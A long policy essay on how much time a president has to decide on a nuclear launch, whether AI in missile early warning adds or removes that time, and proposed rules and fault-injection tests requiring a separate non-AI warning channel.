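Tracking an object for longer improves the evidence but leaves less time to decide, and a president who wants to launch silo missiles before an attack destroys them already has little. In the defence act for fiscal year 2019, Congress called for a study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, written in response by Chambers, Warden and colleagues, assessed the options and described the fear that the United States might launch on a false warning.

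### The time budget

The budget is a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − launch time − confirmation time.

Launch time is how long it takes to send a launch order and carry it out. Confirmation time is the time between the enemy's launch and the last report the president requires.

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and a launch order takes 5. A president willing to act on an AI-processed satellite report that arrives at minute 2 has 23 minutes to decide. Waiting for radar confirmation at minute 15 leaves 10 minutes, a loss of 13. If a submarine-launched missile takes 12 minutes to arrive and radar confirms it at minute 6, waiting for the radar cuts the decision time from 5 minutes to 1, a loss of 4.

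Those numbers are invented. Published estimates of launch time run from 3 to 15 minutes, partly because they measure different things. Blair told the National Security Archive that launching took 3 minutes at most in the early 1970s. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives 5 minutes as the planners' minimum. RAND's 1975 report allowed about 7 minutes for the missiles to reach high altitude. Time to high altitude is the more useful measure, because a missile that has just left its silo is still close to any warhead that explodes there.

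The highest estimate came from McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company. It allowed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the order, and eleven for the crews to act on it. The crews needed that long because the Air Force wanted none of them to launch until all of them were ready. Blair thought the eleven-minute figure was out of date by the early 1970s. If it had been right, a president who waited for radar would have had five minutes at best to decide.

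Blair puts the satellite assessment at about minute 4 and the first radar reports at minutes 10 to 15. The Pentagon's 2025 assessment of China's forces suggests a similar pace there. Chinese satellites reportedly detect a launch in about 90 seconds, and an alert reaches a command centre in three to four minutes. The horizon calculation puts radar confirmation of a submarine-launched missile fired from 2,000 km away at four to five minutes.

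| Attack and evidence awaited | Decision time, invented example | Decision time, published and calculated figures |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, satellite only | 23 min | 19–23 min |
| Intercontinental, satellite and radar | 10 min | 8–17 min |
| Submarine-launched, satellite only | 5 min | 1–5 min |
| Submarine-launched, satellite and radar | 1 min | 0–5 min |

The last column assumes a launch time of 3 to 7 minutes and a flight of 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile or 12 minutes for a submarine missile. On these figures, waiting for radar delays the decision by 6 to 11 minutes for an intercontinental missile. For a submarine missile, which leaves very little time to decide even without the check, the delay is no more than about a minute, because a nearby radar detects the missile almost as soon as the satellite crew has assessed it.

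Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely. Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that it would be 10 minutes at most. New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch* gives a figure from a book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen. In the early 1970s a naval officer told a government advisory committee that the president would have about 20 minutes. The estimates differ partly because they start counting at different points. On Blair's timeline, the president's briefing starts at minute 9, five minutes after the assessment, and takes up some of the remaining time.

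Decision time is limited by the flight time of the first missile that could stop the order, which may be a submarine missile aimed at Washington. In Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair puts the flight time from forward submarines at 15 minutes and says the launch protocol provides enough time "on paper". Officials have long disagreed about how much time is enough. In 1961, when radars gave 15 minutes' warning, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator this was enough to assess the warning, confer with the president and launch every alert bomber and some of the missiles. The National Security Archive calls the same 15 minutes hardly enough to assess the situation, decide and send an order.

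### Checks in series and in parallel

If checks run one after another, their delays add up. If they start together, the president waits only for the slowest.

Suppose a satellite report arrives at minute 2 and radar confirmation at minute 15. An officer's review of the sensor data takes 6 minutes, and comparing the alarm with intelligence takes 2 (both figures are invented). If the officer starts the review after the radar reports and then turns to the intelligence, the checks end at minute 23, leaving 2 minutes to decide. If both checks start at minute 2, they end by minute 8, before the missile rises into the radar's view. The president then still has 10 minutes to decide after the radar confirmation, so the checks take no time away from the decision.

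Checks can run at the same time only if different people do them. An officer who has to read the data, answer the telephone and look up launch notices does these one after another, even if the procedure lists them as simultaneous.

Even with enough staff, running checks in parallel adds some time, because the slowest of several checks tends to take longer than a typical one. Suppose each check is equally likely to take 4 minutes or 10, regardless of how long the others take. One check takes 7 minutes on average, the slower of two takes 8.5, and the slowest of three takes 9.25. A rule that requires only two of three channels to agree can avoid this delay. The second report arrives after 7 minutes on average, and the commander needs the third only if the first two disagree.

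Formalities can take longer than the checks. In June 1980, SAC learned by telephone almost immediately that NORAD's display was clear, but the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real intercontinental missile would have landed. Drills should therefore time both how long contrary evidence takes to reach the decision maker and how long the conference lasts.

### The likely delay of each channel

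The table below uses the invented budget of 23 minutes, which starts with a satellite alert at minute 2. For each channel, it shows how many minutes would remain if the president waited for that channel alone. Most of the waits are estimates.

| Channel | Wait after the first alert | Decision time left |
|---|---|---|
| Launch notices and intelligence assessments already on file | Under 1 min | 22–23 min |
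| Fixed-rule program reading the satellite data | Under 1 min | 22–23 min |
| Second satellite, if it has a view | Under 1 min | 22–23 min |
| Shared US-Russian data centre, if built | 1–2 min | 21–22 min |
| Telephone call to a sensor site or another command post | 1–3 min | 20–22 min |
| Officer or separate crew reading the sensor data | 1–5 min | 18–22 min |
| Radar, intercontinental missile | 8–13 min | 10–15 min |
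| Hotline answer from Moscow | 10–15 min at best | 8–13 min |
| Hotline answer from Beijing | Possibly hours, or no answer | None |
| New photographs and intercepts | Usually hours | None |
| Nuclear detonation | 28 min, or about 8 if submarine missiles land first | None, or 15 min if the command system survives |

The estimate for officers rests on very few cases. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon in November 1979 needed about a minute to see that the sensors contradicted the display, and Petrov needed about five minutes to reach a judgement. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional sergeant who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report an alert, but that limit may also be invented.

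Six of these channels would normally finish before radar detected an intercontinental missile, so a president waiting for radar could use all six without further delay. They would also take little decision time from a president who was unwilling to wait. A five-minute check run between the warning teams' assessment and the president's briefing would finish as the president came on the line.

### Theatre warning puts speed first

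Under the 2011 STRATCOM instruction, as Hayes quotes it, "assured" warning for regional missiles puts "the most expedient reporting timeline" ahead of unambiguous reporting. The first message must estimate when and where the missile will land, and corrections can follow.

Short flights are one reason for this priority. Three minutes of confirmation would use up 40% of a seven-and-a-half-minute flight. Another reason is that troops use the warning to take cover and air-defence crews use it to prepare to fire. A false report wastes some of the troops' time, but some of them may die if the warning comes too late.

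After the 1991 Gulf War, theatre commanders needed "a single, unambiguous report" of missile activity in their area, according to STRATCOM's *Fact Sheets*. Engineers had designed the satellites to warn of attacks on the United States, so the programme office built a separate processing system for theatre commanders, which entered service in March 1995. By 2011, speed had taken priority over removing ambiguity in theatre warning.

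Strategic warning, by contrast, is supposed to become slower under pressure before it becomes less reliable. The instruction allows "potentially degraded timeliness" in the part of the system meant to work until an attack destroys it, but still requires accurate and unambiguous information. The passages Hayes quotes don't include a figure for the delay, and even two minutes could be too long against a submarine missile.

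STRATCOM may have better figures for some of these delays. Hayes says the ten blacked-out measures of theatre warning cover such things as the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology and the margin between warning and impact.

Neither American approach suits a state whose nuclear-armed rival is next door. Missile flight times are as short as in theatre warning, but a false report could start a nuclear war. Such a state could almost never confirm an attack in time to launch before the missiles landed, so it gains more from forces that can survive a first strike than from any improvement to its sensors.

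### When waiting is worth the risk

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of the choice between acting on a warning and waiting for more evidence. In each period, an intelligence analyst receives new signals, updates the probability and likely timing of an attack, and either alerts the decision maker or waits. An alert has a fixed cost, such as the training a fleet misses when it puts to sea, but failing to give one in time costs far more. The model finds the alert time with the lowest expected cost.

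Blum and Paté-Cornell tried their model on the days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. From 27 November, American listening stations picked up nothing from the Japanese aircraft carriers. In the model, that silence is evidence of where the carriers were, because they were more likely to be silent in home waters or far out in the Pacific than near the islands where American analysts expected radio traffic. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert at 1/100,000 of the cost of a surprise attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and assumed that the fleet needed two days to prepare.

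With these numbers, an alert is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a surprise is above about 1 in 100,000. By the model's calculation, an alert was justified on 2 December, five days before the attack. The estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was still tiny then, and it was only 2.5% even on 6 December. Blum and Paté-Cornell chose the costs themselves and acknowledge that the result depends heavily on them.

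The model assumes that war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. It also assumes that an alert costs the same whether or not it is premature. A launch order is different because a missile fired at a country that has not attacked can't be treated as merely early.

The comparison can be adapted by adding the harm of a mistaken launch. Suppose the president will launch now unless there is a reason to wait. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, c the chance that a further check would expose a false alarm, and s the chance that waiting would lose the silo missiles or the means to order their launch. If M is the harm of a mistaken launch and R is the harm of having to respond to a real attack without the silo missiles, waiting is better when

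(1 − p) × c × M > p × s × R.

Suppose radar confirmation takes 13 minutes and exposes 90% of false alarms. Suppose also that in a real attack there is a 2% chance each minute of losing the ability to order a launch. The chance of losing it within 13 minutes is then 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23%.

| Chance that the attack is real | Waiting is better if M is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 × R |
| 90% | 2.3 × R |
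| 99% | 25 × R |
| 99.9% | 260 × R |

These numbers are illustrative. M is a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. R excludes the damage from the attack itself, because the enemy's missiles are already on their way whatever the president decides. If enough submarines would survive to retaliate, R might be small, and waiting would be the better choice even if the president was almost certain that the attack was real. R would be much larger if the silo missiles were the only means of retaliation.

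Supporters of a fast response can object that this considers only one alarm. An adversary who knew that the president would always wait might be more willing to attack. Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches the president once in 1,000 years, and a rule of waiting for radar prevents 90% of the mistaken launches that would follow. The rule then prevents an average of 0.0009 mistaken launches a year. Assuming a war started by mistake is as bad as one started deliberately, the rule would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.0009. Nobody knows either number well enough to tell whether it would.

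In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, giving an alert earlier than the response requires has no benefit. Likewise, if the president could be sure of still being able to give a launch order at the deadline, s would be zero until then, and there would be no reason to decide earlier. Much of the pressure to decide quickly therefore comes from the fear of losing the president or communications. Protecting both better could add more decision time than processing satellite data faster.

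### The case for launching quickly

A country that waits can lose the use of its missiles even before warheads hit the silos. In 1968 SAC planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to stop the missiles from flying out. The planners considered firing on warning the best military answer, though politically unacceptable. This threat is one reason the president can't count on having the full 30 minutes of an intercontinental missile's flight to decide.

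Requiring a second confirmation also gives an attacker a reason to strike the sensors that provide it. If the United States would never launch without radar confirmation, destroying or blinding a few radars might delay its response past the deadline. A written exception for lost radars would reduce that incentive, but it would also make a false alarm more dangerous whenever a radar failed for ordinary reasons.

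The strongest argument for speed is still deterrence. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes how this argument became a response to critics who wanted missiles taken off alert. It is most persuasive for a country with few missiles and no dependable submarines. China's emphasis on rapid response therefore makes some sense, since Richter and Tom trace it to a small nuclear force and a long-standing fear of stronger powers.

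But when one country can launch faster, another can have less time to decide. In the late 1970s, American intelligence reported that as much as 70% of the Soviet intercontinental missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. For Odom, the least comforting part of a similar report was that the United States might get less warning. Each side could then see the other's precautions as preparation for a first strike.

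### Deciding after the attack arrives

The alternative is to accept that some missiles will be lost and retaliate with the rest. In 1962, according to a witness, McNamara angrily told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to make sure enough survived.

In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposed removing both first use and launch on warning from the president's options. He wanted the United States to rely on retaliating after an attack, with a command system that could survive it. The time taken by checks would then matter very little, because the United States would no longer have to launch its silo missiles before they were hit.

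Falcone and colleagues want to keep the option of ordering retaliation early but delay carrying it out. They call this "decide under attack" and credit the idea to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the forces to carry out a delayed strike, then cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact in the meantime, the order would stand.

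They argue that the United States can accept the delay even without counting on submarines. They cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per remaining target than before the attack, because many Russian silos it might have aimed at would be empty.

The weakness of the plan by Falcone and colleagues is that the president can cancel a delayed order only if communications still work. They acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications after the president had given the order. An ordinary breakdown at that point could also prevent cancellation. It would be safer if the forces needed evidence of nuclear explosions on American soil before carrying out a delayed order, so that losing contact could not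 by itself lead to a launch. Falcone and colleagues mention confirmation of impact as one kind of evidence the delay would allow, but they do not require it.

A president might also find it hard to do nothing visible while missiles seemed to be on their way. A delayed order may appeal partly because it gives the president something to do.

### Whether AI gives time back

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could reduce the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts also expect this use of AI to increase decision time.

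Blair's timeline has only about three minutes between the first satellite detection and the warning teams' assessment, so faster processing with AI could save at most that. AI can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner, so if the president waits for radar, a faster satellite assessment adds no decision time unless it also speeds up later steps. It would also do little to shorten the next five minutes, when staff are contacting the people who need to join the call.

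Three minutes could still be enough for a useful check. If AI moved the satellite assessment from minute 4 to minute 2, an officer could spend two minutes checking the raw data without delaying the warning. This is the best version of the argument, but it depends on commanders reserving those minutes for the check.

A faster system might not give people more time to decide. It could lead commanders to expect faster decisions, or planners might build a quicker response around it. Messmer cites reports that Israeli officers using Lavender, an AI system that identifies targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. Lavender is not a nuclear warning system, but these reports suggest that speeding up the machine's part of a task doesn't always leave people more time for theirs.

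The early-warning satellites of the 1970s are a closer precedent. They nearly doubled the warning time, which helped make launch on warning practical. But they also helped officers recognise the false alarm of November 1979, so planners had not used all of the benefit for launch on warning.

The evidence that China would use minutes saved by AI to act faster is indirect. The writings that Richter and Tom studied show a preference for speed, but not how China would use the saved time.

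### Automated retaliation

A government that doubts its leaders would survive long enough to order retaliation could arrange for it without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so a person still made the final decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

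A system that ensured retaliation even if the capital was destroyed could relieve time pressure, because a leader who trusted it would have less reason to act on an uncertain warning. It would have to respond only after an attack had landed. A system that launched automatically on a warning alone would leave no decision time and would remove the people who caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

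Schwartz and Horowitz also worry that a government might automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. When an automated system would carry out Russia's nuclear threat, respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down. This result gives a reckless leader a reason to automate, though survey answers may not predict what a government would do in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate their weapons, because computers can malfunction and be hacked.

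In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation systems. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have one.

### Reversible steps first

A fast, unreliable warning can still be useful if the president can undo the first response. A 1960 National Security Council study noted that bombers could be recalled but missiles could not, and said it was doubtful that American doctrine would allow missile launches on warning alone. Two decades later, Reagan's directive on nuclear planning made a similar distinction, requiring the United States to be ready to launch its recallable bombers on warning of an attack.

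The waiting model supports this approach. Starting a conference does almost no harm compared with being unprepared for a real attack, so even a small chance of an attack justifies starting one. Launching a missile requires far stronger evidence. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that waiting for certainty can be disastrous. Her examples concern intelligence before a war, when commanders can take many useful precautions short of attacking, as they also can in the first minutes of a missile alarm.

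One possible sequence for an intercontinental attack would be:

| Evidence | Likely time | Permitted response | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single channel, including the AI | Minutes 2–4 | Open a conference, locate the president, start the non-AI checks | Yes |
| An officer's reading of the data agrees | Minutes 3–9 | Start bomber engines, prepare command aircraft, move the president | Yes, but an adversary may notice |
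| Radar agrees | Minutes 10–15 | Send alert bombers into the air, brief launch options | Yes, while communications work |
| Independent channels still agree, including one without AI | By minutes 23–27 | Launch silo missiles, if the president so decides | No |
| Nuclear explosions confirmed | After impact | Retaliate with surviving forces | No |

The times in the first three rows are estimates, and those in the fourth follow from a launch time of 3 to 7 minutes. Bombers are less useful in this role than in 1980 because the United States took them off round-the-clock alert in 1991. Few could take off within minutes unless commanders had already loaded them in a crisis.

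Reversible steps can be dangerous too, because an adversary who sees bombers taking off may not know that they have orders to turn back. For this reason, Falcone and colleagues suggest keeping bombers on the ground at first while preparing the submarines and land-based missiles. The early steps should be the ones least visible from outside, even if that leaves the bombers less protected.

Each step may also make it harder for people to stop. In June 1980, even the conference meant to resolve the false alarm led to another aircraft taking off. Each new stage should therefore require new evidence, and the order to stand down should be as quick to send as the order to prepare.

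If the missile comes from a submarine, radar may confirm the attack at minute 5, which may also be the deadline for launching the silo missiles. The president could still move to safety, or pass authority to someone elsewhere, but would have almost no time to check whether the warning was true.

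## Rules and reviews that could require a non-AI channel

A command that keeps a non-AI channel by choice can drop it when money or staff run short. A rule would make that harder, but several existing rules cover only the decision to launch, not the warning that leads to it. Even a rule that covers warning may require only a person in the chain, who may see only what a model has selected.

### Agreements between governments

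In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

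The statement's wording on human control covers only the decision to launch. If an AI reported a false attack and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have controlled the decision, so the launch would comply with the statement. The two leaders also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which could apply to warning but sets no standard for it.

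Neither government seems to have withdrawn the statement, but it is a political commitment with no deadlines or inspections. The AI-incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 doesn't extend that commitment to nuclear attack warning. Scharre and Depp (2026) had argued for such a commitment before the two leaders made it. They call it a valuable first step and think much work remains.

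In an earlier text, at the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States went further, promising to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise covers warning, because warning informs those decisions. But the conference ended without an agreed final document, and the promise commits only those three governments.

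In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Those systems include warning, but the resolution again mainly calls for human control and oversight rather than a non-AI channel. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not binding. UN and treaty meetings in 2026 may have produced newer wording.

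### American policy and law

The phrase about informing the decision also appears in American policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2026). The primer listed no later review as of January 2026. However, the Biden administration wrote the 2022 review, and it is unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives that commitment.

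This is the broadest American promise about AI and nuclear warning, but it doesn't require a non-AI channel. A commander could satisfy it by having an officer approve each AI-generated alert, even if the officer had no other evidence.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three ways that might happen: by affecting how the weapons work, by affecting "the validation of communication from command authorities", or by weakening "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision. All three concern the weapons or the orders sent to them, so they don't support reading "nuclear safeguards" to include checks on warning, though a lawyer might still argue for that reading.

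The same section does mention warning. According to an unofficial copy, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, Congress saw opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of "early warning networks" and urged particular care to keep AI from putting critical strategic assets at greater risk. A sense of Congress is a nonbinding opinion, so it does not require any testing.

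An older law, section 1644 of the fiscal 2022 act, explicitly covers warning. It ordered "an independent review of the safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that combines data from the warning sensors. The review was meant partly to prevent cyber and other risks that could lead to inadvertent nuclear use. This is the best legal precedent for examining a non-AI channel, although reviewers can only recommend one.

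Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires a team to write a standard Pentagon-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A missile-warning filter might have fewer, depending on whether the Pentagon counts only the crews who operate it or everyone who receives its alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a selective summary, lists no provision specific to nuclear warning.

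The fiscal 2027 act is unfinished. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, eight days after a vote to begin debate failed in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to add AI safeguards in the autumn. The House bill would set up a programme to record AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. That could help engineers learn how warning models fail, but it would not give commanders another source of evidence. Both chambers' drafts also address autonomous weapons, which are a separate issue from attack warning.

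A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it in June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Before the Pentagon could deploy a "high-consequence" AI application, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and that staff had fallback procedures in case it failed. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions NC3, but the only nuclear uses the defence secretary must designate are choosing targets and carrying out a launch or detonation. Another section would ban AI from those uses. The testing and fallback rules would therefore apply to nuclear warning only if the secretary chose to add it.

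A fallback procedure also differs from a non-AI channel. Crews use a fallback when they know the AI has failed, but a convincing false alarm gives no sign of failure.

| Text | Does it cover warning? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | No, only the decision | Political commitment, apparently still standing |
| British, French and American promise, 2022 | Yes, as part of "informing" the decision | Political commitment by three governments |
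| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes, as part of nuclear command systems | Adopted, not binding |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, as part of "informing" the decision | No later review listed in January 2026; present weight unclear |
| Fiscal 2022 act, section 1644 | Yes, by name | Law, but it orders only a review |
| Fiscal 2025 act, section 1638 | Only as an opportunity for AI | Law, but only a statement of opinion and policy |
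| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 | Possibly, depending on the number of users | Law; framework due in June 2027 |
| Fiscal 2027 act | Possibly, through reports of AI failures | Not final |
| Gillibrand bill | Only if the defence secretary adds it | Sent to committee in June |

None of these texts requires evidence to reach the president without passing through a trained model.

### Proposals that reach further

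The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five defence and nuclear bodies write one standard for judging AI in nuclear systems. Testers would measure how often a model invents information when given data like those it would process in service. They would watch operators use it while "tired, distracted, or under pressure", and would attack the software to see how the model and the crew responded. AI used for warning would face stricter oversight than AI used, for example, to model how warheads age.

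These are the right conditions for a test, and they would answer some of the doubts about laboratory experiments on automation bias. The weakness is that the memo has the Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM apply the standard, so the command that runs the system would help to grade it. The framework also examines the AI itself, so a model could pass even if commanders had no other source of warning.

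In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to protect nuclear and related systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct these reviews and to cover AI in them. She argues that human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up.

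Williams also thinks that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumptions that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Periodic reviews suit this problem because a software update can add an AI model to a channel that had none at the last review. But reviews also need a standard to apply, because without one, reviewers could accurately describe every use of AI in the warning system and still leave the commander with no non-AI alternative.

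Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year, using whatever mix of AI and other systems they choose. They borrow the idea of a numerical standard from nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. With such a benchmark, regulators can set a required result and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The commission illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether a cord or an automatic device opens it.

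One objection to fixed rules, including rules about human control, is that a state can follow them and still be at high risk. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 statement. But nobody can measure a risk of one in ten million a year in a warning system. Reactor engineers can pool failure records for similar pumps and valves from many plants, whereas each country has one warning system and very few serious false alarms to study.

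The earlier event-tree example shows how much would depend on guesses. If the second channel and the crew in it err independently, the target is met as long as the president launches on fewer than one in 365 of the false alarms that get through. With the shared fault, the limit is one in about 380,000. No exercise could show which case applied, let alone how a president would behave.

Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They also note that reactor regulators did not rely on risk calculations alone, but kept a fixed rule requiring layers of safety systems that are very unlikely to fail together. Requiring a non-AI channel would be a similar rule. Risk calculations could then help engineers find the channel's weakest part, even if the overall risk estimate was unreliable.

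Higgins makes the most direct demands, calling for warning systems that "can still function without AI" if it fails or becomes unavailable, and for leaders who are "never solely reliant on AI for information". The first demand alone could produce a backup that sits idle during a false alarm. Together, the two suggest a workable rule that the non-AI channel must run whenever the AI does and report to the commander separately.

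### How to test a requirement

The test includes an inspection, which could start from the engineers' record of each data path. The channel would fail if inspectors found a trained model handling the evidence at any stage, even if the channel had done well in exercises.

The other part is fault injection, in which testers break or corrupt something to see what happens. They would stay off the live network, as in other drills. The crew would know it was an exercise, but not which fault to expect.

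| Injected fault | What testers measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops working | Minutes until the non-AI report reaches the commander | The report takes longer than the command had promised |
| The AI reports a false attack | Whether the non-AI channel contradicts it, and when the commander hears | The channel repeats the false attack, or the contradiction comes after the president's briefing would have begun |
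| The AI discards a recorded real launch | Whether the non-AI channel reports it | No report reaches the commander |
| Bad data enter before the two channels divide | Whether both make the same mistake | Both report an attack and nobody warns that they share a source |
| The non-AI line goes dead | Whether the commander learns that it is dead | The crew reports the silence as "no attack" |

The fourth fault, a common-cause failure, is the hardest to test well because testers have to know what the channels share before they can corrupt it. It also matters most, because a channel that makes the same mistakes as the AI can't confirm the AI's warnings.

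The command should set the time limits before the exercise. If it chose them afterwards, it could call any delay acceptable.

Someone outside STRATCOM should receive the full results. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation already reports to Congress on new weapons, and Congress's auditors examined NORAD's warning computers in 1981. The armed services committees could hear the details in closed session. The fiscal 2026 act also protects some of the teams that could do the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must certify certain matters to Congress before eliminating cyber red teams that support operational tests.

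### What a few exercises can show

A channel that passes 20 out of 20 exercises could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, by the same arithmetic as for filters and crews. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive passes, or 58 years of weekly exercises. Showing directly that accidental launches happen less than once in ten million years would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch.

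More exercises wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because testers only inject faults they have thought of. Before November 1979, few people would have thought to check what happens when test software appears on the live display. Crews and software also change, so results from ten years ago may not apply to the current system.

A few exercises are much better at exposing a bad channel. If a channel fails 20% of the time, there is an 89% chance that it will fail at least one of ten exercises. Engineers can also look for the cause of a failure, which may be more useful than the score.

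Requiring a perfect score, however, can give a commander a reason to ask for easier tests. If a crew must catch 59 planted errors in a row, enough to show a failure rate below 5%, a good crew that misses only 2% would pass just 30% of the time. Allowing one miss in 93 planted errors gives nearly the same assurance, and the same crew would pass 44% of the time. The channel should still fail outright if it contains a trained model or reports a dead line as "no attack", because the command can correct both faults.

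### Objections

Secrecy limits outside scrutiny, since warning procedures are among the most closely guarded in any military. But Congress has already ordered an independent review of these systems, so scrutiny is possible in principle. Under the fiscal 2026 act, when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days giving the reason and expected duration, and it can put sensitive details in a classified annex, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. A command that had to switch off its non-AI channel could report it the same way.

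A non-AI channel would probably cost little compared with the rest of NC3. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year. Using invented figures, a separate crew of 15 at $200,000 a person, plus $100 million for equipment and software, would cost $103 million a year, or about 0.7% of the annual NC3 cost. Hiring engineers who can maintain a second set of software may be harder than funding the channel.

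Within the Pentagon, the push for speed may be a bigger obstacle. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the phrase "speed wins" and treated moving too slowly as the greater risk. In June a presidential memorandum ordered a review of buying rules to bring in the most advanced models quickly. A non-AI channel running in parallel need not delay a model's purchase or its alerts, but officials in a hurry may still see it as an obstacle.

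Scharre and Depp report that AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Some may therefore think a rule is premature, but this is a reason to write it now, while some of the older processing software still exists. Rebuilding a non-AI channel after the military has retired that software and its operators would cost more.

The results of fault injection could also help an enemy, because they show which faults deceive the warning system. Governments should therefore publish the requirement but keep the scores and faults secret. A rule that made a launch depend on the second channel would also give an enemy a reason to attack that channel, as with radar confirmation. Requiring only a report of the channel's evidence, if any, avoids most of this problem because the president can still act without confirmation.

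No country can verify that another is complying. Satellites can count silos but can't show whether a program in a command centre contains a trained model, and a government could show visitors one system and use another. Saltini and Pan see this as a reason to agree on broad safety goals instead of detailed rules. But a promise to keep the risk below one in ten million would be even harder to check, because it would depend on each government's secret estimates of its own failures.

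Verification matters less for a requirement to keep a non-AI channel than for limits on missiles. A country that gives up missiles is weaker if its rival cheats, but keeping a non-AI channel makes it less likely to start a war by mistake whatever its rival does, which benefits both. The United States would therefore have good reason to adopt the requirement alone, and could then describe the general method to Russia and China without sharing results. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards, and a state that had already tested such a safeguard would know what to propose.
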